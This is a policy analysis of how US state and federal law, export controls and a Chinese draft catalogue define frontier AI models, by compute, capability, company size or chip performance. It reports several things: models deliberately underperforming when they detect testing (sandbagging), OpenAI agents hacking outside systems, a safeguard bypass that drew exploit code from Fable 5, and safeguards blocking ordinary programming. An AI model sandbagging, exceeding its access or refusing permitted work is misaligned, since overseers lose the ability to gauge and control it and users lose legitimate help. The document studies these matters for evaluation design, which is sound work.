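The review will probably lead to a higher threshold. The law directs the department to reserve the term "frontier model" for models at the frontier of development, and Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 to grow quickly. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also links the yearly review to the prospect that a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time. But a higher threshold would exempt more of the efficient models that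 the legislature worried about in its findings.

In November another agency made much broader proposals, calling for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The meaning of "frontier model" would matter less for those standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies the policies should cover among the choices California has to make.

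### How a model gains ability without passing 10^26

Besides algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more from each training operation, several ways of improving a model are hard to account for with a training-compute threshold. In the formulas below, N is the number of parameters that each token passes through.

| Method | Do SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count it? | How to estimate the operations |
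|---|---|---|
| More computation when the model answers | No | 2 × N for each token it writes |
| Reinforcement learning after the initial training | Yes | 2 × N for each token of practice, plus 6 × N for each token used to update the model |
| Distillation from a larger model | Only the smaller model's own training | 6 × N for each training token, with N for the smaller model |

A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation when answering, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by making many attempts and picking the best. The state laws count only the computing power used to train a model, so they leave this out.

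Including the compute used to run a model would be difficult. Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 1,000 = 4 × 10^14 operations. Making 100 attempts with 100,000 tokens of reasoning each takes ten thousand times as much, or 4 × 10^18 operations. That is a 25-millionth of 10^26. If the law instead added up every answer the model ever gave, a popular model would eventually pass 10^26 without becoming more capable. A useful rule would probably need a separate test, such as what the model can do with a stated amount of compute per task.

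**Reinforcement learning.** During reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both name this method. Suppose the developer of the same model first trains it on 50 trillion tokens, then has it make 100 attempts at each of 10 million problems. If an attempt takes 30,000 tokens, that is 3 × 10^13 tokens of practice:

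- Initial training: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25
- Writing the attempts: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25
- Updating the model on them: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25
- Total: 1.08 × 10^26

The model exceeds the threshold by 8 per cent. If the developer left out the writing step, on the grounds that it changes no parameters, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the law would not apply. The statutes include "computing for" reinforcement learning, which cannot happen without the attempts the model writes, so counting the writing step is the better reading. But SB 53 prescribes no method of calculation, whereas the European Commission's guidelines specify which operations count and how accurate an estimate has to be.

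Because the total is cumulative, a model can also cross the threshold long after its release if the developer keeps training it. Including later training suits a law about capability better than counting only the first run. The total is still a crude measure, since an operation used for reinforcement learning counts the same as one used for initial training, even if it adds far more to, say, the model's programming ability.

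Suppose the developer now distills this model by having it write 10 trillion tokens of text and training a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the threshold. Adding the 4 × 10^24 operations used to write the text would still leave the total below the threshold. The total would pass it only if it included the larger model's own training, which neither statute mentions.

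A distilled model is usually weaker than the model it learned from, but Burden and colleagues found in tests that it can be stronger than older models trained with far more compute.

New York's lawmakers had noticed this gap, and the original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, a figure given in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. At the prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a model with 60 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model would cost only about $670,000, so the clause would not have covered it. The clause was still useful, though it would have covered only fairly large distilled models. The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole article and left the clause out.

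### Covering developers instead of models

A law that covers companies rather than models avoids much of this arithmetic. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The rules would apply to a company once it passed a size threshold, such as a set amount of yearly spending on AI research and development.

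They argued that many of the risks come from how a company works, such as how well it guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models, rather than from any one finished model. They also thought that a compute threshold would become a poorer guide as developers relied more on reinforcement learning and on computation while answering. Under such a rule, the distilled model in the example above would be covered because of who made it, and a start-up training its first model would know that it was exempt.

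The obvious objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that a small firm could build a dangerous model. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips to train its V3 model at about $5.6 million, which many companies could afford. That figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier models, so a firm with a low-cost final training run may spend much more on research. But a firm that starts from another developer's published weights, or builds a specialised biological model, can be small even when those costs are counted. The approach would miss both kinds of firm unless a separate rule covered them.

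SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act combine the two approaches. They use compute to determine whether a developer is covered and revenue to determine how much it has to do. The developers below are hypothetical.

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Trained a model above 10^26; revenue of $2 billion | All of them, including a published safety framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
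| Trained a model above 10^26; revenue of $50 million, but $3 billion from investors | Basic reports on each new model, and reports of serious incidents |
| Largest model at 5 × 10^25; revenue of $2 billion | None |
| Fine-tuned another company's open model, which took more than 10^26 | Probably none |

When a firm fine-tunes a frontier model using only a little computing power, the modified model is also a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its total. But the firm does not become a frontier developer by doing so, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

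Requiring both tests for the heavier duties protects small companies, but it doesn't cover dangerous models below 10^26. The third developer might be rich, experienced and close to the frontier, yet it has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would probably cover that developer. SB 53 only encourages developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold.

Revenue is also a strange measure of a young AI company, which may spend billions before it sells anything. New York's original test would have dealt with the second developer better, because it covered any company that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment replaced that test with the revenue test. One advantage of revenue is that companies already calculate it for their accounts. The law also counts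 affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot escape the law by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes much further in this direction. Its measures of a developer include:

- a market value above $10 billion, if AI makes up a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI
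- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or in revenue from AI products
- more than 500 employees working on AI
- training compute above 10^26, or whatever figure a commission later sets.

The initiative adds a separate requirement about the capability of the developer's systems. A company would find it hard to stay below so many measures at once, but the capability requirement brings back the problem of testing systems, which a measure of size was supposed to avoid.

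### Federal bills in 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the 2026 proposals differ in whom they would cover. A bipartisan draft from June would have put duties on "large developers" and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a ban would threaten the state thresholds, whatever amount of compute they specify.

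24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress set its threshold at 10^25. In October David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the trend, since dozens of models had reached that level by mid-2025. But efficient models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro are close to 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would leave out some systems only a few months behind the best.

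Three later proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would each create a Commerce Department regulator that could have advanced models tested and, if necessary, blocked. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of them would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's definitions could survive alongside a federal one. The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal body hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, so a regulator could restrict it directly instead of only using it to identify models.

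Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, training runs will be 8 to 11 times larger by then, and a threshold of 10^26 will be about as selective as one of 10^25 is today.

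## The US designation of models by cyber capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, identifies advanced models by their "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning roughly how well they can attack or defend computer systems. It mentions neither architecture nor training compute. Two months before the order, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking.

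### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order. Section 3 sets out this procedure:

1. Within 60 days, several departments and agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. They may share its results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
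2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security and science officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
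5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. Under a draft from May, the government would have asked for access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (May 2026). The final order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. A developer that releases a model to its partners a month before the public could therefore give the government access two months before the public release.

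In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order "does not define covered frontier model". The order only sets out who will define the term and what kind of evidence they will use, much as OpenAI and Microsoft once left the meaning of AGI to a panel. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), noted that the head of an intelligence agency makes the decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the scheme could miss models if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow.

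### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government restricted two models without using this procedure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.
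- **12 June:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** The department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access to both models.

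The order to suspend access followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, a threshold set at the level of ability in Amazon's report would have covered a large share of the models then on sale.

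The government was therefore responding to a failed safeguard, whereas the benchmark in the executive order is supposed to measure ability. The order doesn't specify whether to test models with their safeguards on. The two products would get the same score without safeguards, because they are the same model underneath, but Fable 5 would do much worse on hacking tasks with them. Executive Order 14110 counted dangerous abilities even in models with safeguards. That approach is better if thieves might steal the weights, though testing with safeguards on better measures what an ordinary customer can do.

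The Commerce Department named the models, so it did not need a definition. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June as ending the licence requirement for exports "of the Mythos or Fable models". A list of names is precise, but other developers cannot tell from it whether their own models might be controlled next.

The department did not publish its June order or the reasons for it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It had often done so for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. According to a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review, officials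 were unlikely to have used the department's list of controlled items instead, because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to that list.

### Voluntary review or licensing

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its model GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it limited the 26 June release to a preview for a small group of partners. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner writes that the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the administration's steps together amount to one. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, so he does not consider OpenAI's agreement truly voluntary.

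Others had reached this conclusion in June, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The think tank's post said that the order "claimed to establish a voluntary testing program" but was really setting up a preapproval system.

The order's ban on mandatory licensing is weak evidence against Conner because, as an essay in Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system in that order without a supporting statute. It used export law against Anthropic instead. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and early July, when two leading developers needed the government's consent to offer their best models to the public. It is harder to establish whether the word also describes the months since then, because the government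 has kept the rules secret.

If the process does work like licensing, the definition of a covered model matters much more, because a developer who may have to withdraw a product used by millions of people needs to know in advance whether the definition applies. A vague definition is tolerable when developers are free to ignore a review.

### What is public about the threshold

The benchmark, the threshold and the voluntary framework were all due by 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The threshold is classified, and the government does not appear to have confirmed publicly that the NSA's director has set it.

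On 4 August, officials presented the framework to a group of companies but said they would not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, August 2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, one source summarized the government's message to companies for Axios as "you know when you're making" a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

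The executive order calls for a benchmark threshold, which could be a fixed level of danger. The reported definition instead uses "state-of-the-art", which is a moving standard, so a model could stop qualifying when rivals overtake it, even though it would be just as good at hacking as before.

The framework also covers only "closed-source" models, so it excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, however capable they are. Testing before release is especially valuable for open-weight models because developers cannot take the weights back and users can remove the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, noted that the framework leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme might not have reached those developers anyway. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that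 officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

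In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. In a letter dated 30 October, they withheld all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index. One record is the seven-page framework, and another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to "a covered model". The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials may have been treating some models as covered five weeks before the framework existed, although whoever compiled the index could have applied the term in hindsight.

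Outsiders also have less evidence for guessing the threshold. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

### What a cyber test can detect

A test of cyber capability measures something close to the danger the order is meant to address. It applies equally to transformers and recurrent networks. It can identify a small distilled model that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss, and it can reflect what a model gains from long reasoning or from software tools. A huge model that is bad at hacking would not qualify. A cyber test is also more direct evidence of danger than the general score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU. However, its scope is narrow, and it does not cover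 a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model is also good at hacking.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. That network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded against it.

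A regulator that set its threshold at the small network would have designated a model in April, while one that chose the hardest network would have designated none until GPT-6 Astra. The small-network threshold would have provided up to eight months' warning, but would also have covered models that could not yet break into a well-secured company.

The December result also depended on the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models might do worse against a company with an alert security team. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168, so an attacker with $100,000 could afford nearly 600 runs at that price.

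Both models won every completed run, so the institute needs a harder network to find out which is better. This saturation is a serious problem for ranking models. It is a smaller problem for applying a threshold, because a regulator who only needs to know whether a model can break into a well-secured network can already tell from these runs.

### Testing before the model is finished

Like the EU's proposed score, a cyber test gives a result only once a model exists. By then, the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally, which can also be dangerous. Nolan reported that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems this summer, so a review just before release would have come too late.

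One solution is to test during training, by running the benchmark on each copy of the model that developers save as they train it. The executive order allows this by letting developers ask about models "under development". But Nolan wrote that officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early copies. They had some reason to, since an early copy can be much weaker than the finished model.

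A safety margin can correct for that weakness. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it succeeds at 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that the score can rise by at most 20 percentage points between one test and the next. The regulator should then act at 40 per cent:

alarm level = danger level − largest likely rise between tests

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin. A large margin means more false alarms, because some models will reach 40 per cent but never 60. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off in Fable 5's safeguards, which block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. After Anthropic tightened them in response to Amazon's report, the safeguards blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming.

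The margin is hard to choose when ability rises suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never defeated the hardest British network, while GPT-6 Astra defeated it in every completed run, so a score that counted only complete victories would not have shown the rise coming. Testers can reduce this problem by also counting the attack steps a model completes.

A company can also act on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks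 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

This threshold concerns research rather than hacking, but the same approach could work for a cyber threshold. It removes the delay, since precautions can start before a dangerous model exists, but it also makes the threshold depend on judgement. Anthropic can commit itself based on its own forecast. A government that restricted a company's product because of what a future model might do would have a much harder case to defend in court.

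### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do, because testers may write poor instructions, leave out a useful tool or stop too early. The number of attempts alone can change the result greatly. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
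|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would probably fail all ten attempts in a test and look safe, but an attacker who can try a hundred times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Even a model with a true success rate of 26 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers can give the model at least as many attempts, and as much computing, as a determined attacker could use. They can also set the threshold lower to account for techniques that attackers may discover later.

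A model may also underperform because its developer trained it to refuse hacking tasks or to fail at them. It might even detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Testers can ask for a version without safeguards and briefly train it on similar tasks, which may bring out hidden ability. They can also look for odd results, such as a model writing excellent software but failing to find simple faults in it. None of these checks proves that a model has shown its full ability, and they all require much more cooperation from the developer than checking a compute figure.

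### Secret tests and secret thresholds

The test questions have to stay secret so that developers cannot train for them, but the threshold can be public. A government could announce, for example, that it will designate any model that takes over a small company network without help in half of its attempts, while keeping the network's design secret. Developers could then build similar networks and estimate in advance whether their models would be designated.

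The US government argues that releasing the withheld documents could cause "grave damage to national security". A published threshold might reveal which attacks officials fear most, or which they cannot yet stop. But a general description like the one above would reveal little of this, and the British institute has published far more detail about its own tests.

The executive order lets a developer who cannot learn the threshold ask the government about a particular model. This helps the large companies that officials invited to the White House in August. It is less useful to a small developer planning a model for next year, because that developer has nothing to submit yet. It also has no access to the framework unless it is part of the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

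## Neural computers and chip performance in export controls

Unlike the secret cyber threshold, most export controls on hardware set published technical limits, so an engineer with a data sheet can usually check whether a product exceeds them. Governments have kept lists of controlled goods since the Cold War, and the history of these lists shows how technical definitions become outdated. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the US list, called the Commerce Control List. Much of it follows the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

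### The architectures in entry 4A004

Entry 4A004 of the US list covers systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, as does Wassenaar's entry 4.A.4. Both entries define these computers by architecture alone and set no minimum performance, so they cover even a low-powered laboratory prototype.

The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines a neural computer as a device designed or modified to mimic a neuron or a group of neurons. Its distinguishing feature is a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among its components, "based on previous data". The official *Definition of Terms* (2001) already included this wording, so it is older than today's neuromorphic chips. The US government revised 4A004 and 49 other entries through a rule in the Federal Register (2018) but kept the three architectures.

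Whether a modern chip fits depends on where its learning happens:

- Intel's Loihi 2 has artificial neurons that exchange brief signals, and its circuits can adjust the strength of connections while it runs. That satisfies "weights". It satisfies "numbers" only if reducing a connection's strength to zero counts as removing the connection.
- IBM's TrueNorth also imitates neurons, but its users train the network on another computer and then load the result. The chip cannot change its own weights, so it probably falls outside the definition.
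- A graphics processor can train a neural network, but it does so by running software that rewrites numbers in ordinary memory. On a natural reading it is not a neural computer, although it does most of the world's neural-network training.

Neither the Bureau nor any outside expert appears to have published an answer for these chips. Exporters can ask the Bureau to classify a product, but the Bureau doesn't normally publish its replies.

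The term "systolic array" causes the opposite problem. Engineers use it to mean a grid of simple cells that each do a small calculation and pass the result to a neighbour in a regular rhythm. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which train its Gemini models, are built around such a grid. But the legal definition requires that the flow and modification of data be "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". A TPU's user chooses which matrices to multiply but cannot control individual gates. Read literally, the definition excludes the best-known systolic arrays in use. It fits reconfigurable chips better, since their users can rewire the logic. No official ruling on TPUs appears to be public either.

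The gap matters little in practice, because other entries cover powerful TPUs by their speed.

### Measuring whole computers

The lists have long used performance as the criterion for ordinary digital computers. From the early 1990s the measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This replaced a question about design with a numerical threshold, which officials had to keep raising. The table shows the level above which a computer generally needed a licence for export to countries such as China. The figures before 2002 are for civilian buyers.

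| Year | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | CTP | 7,000 MTOPS |
| 1999 | CTP | 12,300 MTOPS |
| 2001 | CTP | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | CTP | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | Adjusted peak performance | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| 2012 | Adjusted peak performance | 3 weighted teraflops |
| 2018 | Adjusted peak performance | 29 weighted teraflops |
| 2026 | Adjusted peak performance | 70 weighted teraflops |

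The CTP threshold rose 27-fold in six years. Clinton administration officials argued that they could not control machines that shops sold everywhere, and that trying would cost American manufacturers sales without making the country safer. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer under the government's rules. Buyers could also connect many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the export control system ineffective, partly for this reason.

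Wassenaar's members then agreed on adjusted peak performance (APP), which the United States adopted in April 2006. Officials considered it simpler to calculate and better at separating high-end machines from common ones. One takes the number of 64-bit floating-point operations that each processor can perform per second, in trillions, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

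APP gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 to others. The technical note, which also appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012), leaves out processors joined only by a local network, so APP did not solve the problem of clusters.

APP also measured the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need 64-bit precision, but neural networks work well with 16-bit numbers or shorter ones. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Even at the higher weight, its APP is 17.6, well below the 2018 threshold of 29. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra is far better for AI but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so its APP is only about 1.2.

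### The chip rules of 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to control chips by their speed at the shorter arithmetic used in AI. Officials said that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, including its nuclear weapons, and to carry out surveillance and other human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

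- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

The first figure later got the name total processing performance (TPP). For the A100, the calculation starts with 432 matrix-multiplying units. Each performs 256 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second:

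1. Steps per second: 432 × 256 × (1.41 × 10^9) ≈ 1.56 × 10^14, or 156 trillion
2. Operations per second: 2 × 156 trillion = 312 trillion, because each step is a multiplication and an addition
3. TPP: 312 × 16 = 4,992

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a company from changing the result by quoting a different precision. The A100 does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. TPP counts a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one. Among the older measures, CTP counted it as half and APP ignores it.

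The second condition reflected how developers train large models. They split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid them by making a chip that failed one. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed, cut its link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, to make the H800.

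With the slower links, training slows by a smaller percentage than communication does. If a chip computes for one second in each training step and then exchanges 60 gigabytes, the exchange takes 0.1 seconds at the A100's speed and 0.15 at the A800's, so the whole step takes less than 5 per cent longer. Engineers can reduce the delay further by having the chip compute while it communicates, as DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

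### Performance density and its successors

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition, since chips with slower links were still good enough to train very large models. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence for China. Officials also expected buyers to combine many smaller chips to get the same total, so they added performance density: TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip designed for data centres with a TPP of at least 1,600 is covered too if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier, with a lighter procedure for some destinations, covers data-centre chips that meet either of two combinations:

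- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so the rule would cover them. If it cut the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and the rule would not cover it. Designers can still avoid the rule by making chips small enough, but buyers then have to connect many of them.

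| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Covered by the 2022 conditions? | Covered by the 2023 conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below one limit and its density is slightly below another. Because the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 fast links again. It also gave the chip very fast memory, which matters most when a model is answering users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 because of the chip's memory and link speeds. The government began to approve sales later that year.

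The threshold also covered at least one consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China, with a TPP just below 4,800.

In January 2026 the United States reopened a route for selling China the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the A100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes this alongside growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to chips through the cloud. The new policy kept the definition of a controlled chip but changed how officials review licence applications. They now consider an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes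 per second. Nvidia's B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

No later rule appears to have replaced TPP and performance density by early December 2026, so the US list still defines AI chips by hardware performance, while 4A004 defines its three kinds of computer by architecture. Chip performance is an even less direct proxy for a dangerous model than training compute, because the same chip can train a chatbot or forecast the weather, and buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by name in June.

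### China's draft list of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives many of the thresholds from the annex. 荣智慧's article in the magazine 南风窗, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), adds details about agents.

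| Technology | Condition | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models (restricted) | Any one of: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top 10 at the time of export | Compute, size or capability |
| Agents (restricted) | For example, splitting a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and completing 90% of them | Capability |
| AI chip design (restricted) | 14 nanometres or below | Manufacturing process |
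| Computing clusters (restricted) | Technology for more than 10,000 accelerator cards | Size of the hardware |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service (prohibited) | Any size | Training data |
| Agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work (prohibited) | High performance, by the standard for restricted agents | Use and capability |

The draft joins its three tests for large models with "or", so a model below the compute threshold can still qualify by its size or ranking. This avoids the mistake in the American rule of 2022. But the parameter test may cover models that took fairly little compute to train. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula, about a fourteenth of the compute threshold.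 The draft would still restrict it if the parameter test counts every parameter.

The ranking test has the same moving standard as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. According to Token Runner, the annex specifies "mainstream public evaluations", and such lists often rank different models tenth. A company could also push its own older model out of the top ten by releasing several better ones. A moving test is still easier to comply with in export control than in a rule about training, because the model already exists when the company decides to export it, and the company can look up the model's rank.

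As 荣智慧 points out, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but ranks in the global top ten. The draft would still hardly affect it, because DeepSeek has published the weights and the draft exempts technology that is already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so that exemption does not cover it. New open-source releases are not exempt, but the ministry would license them automatically.

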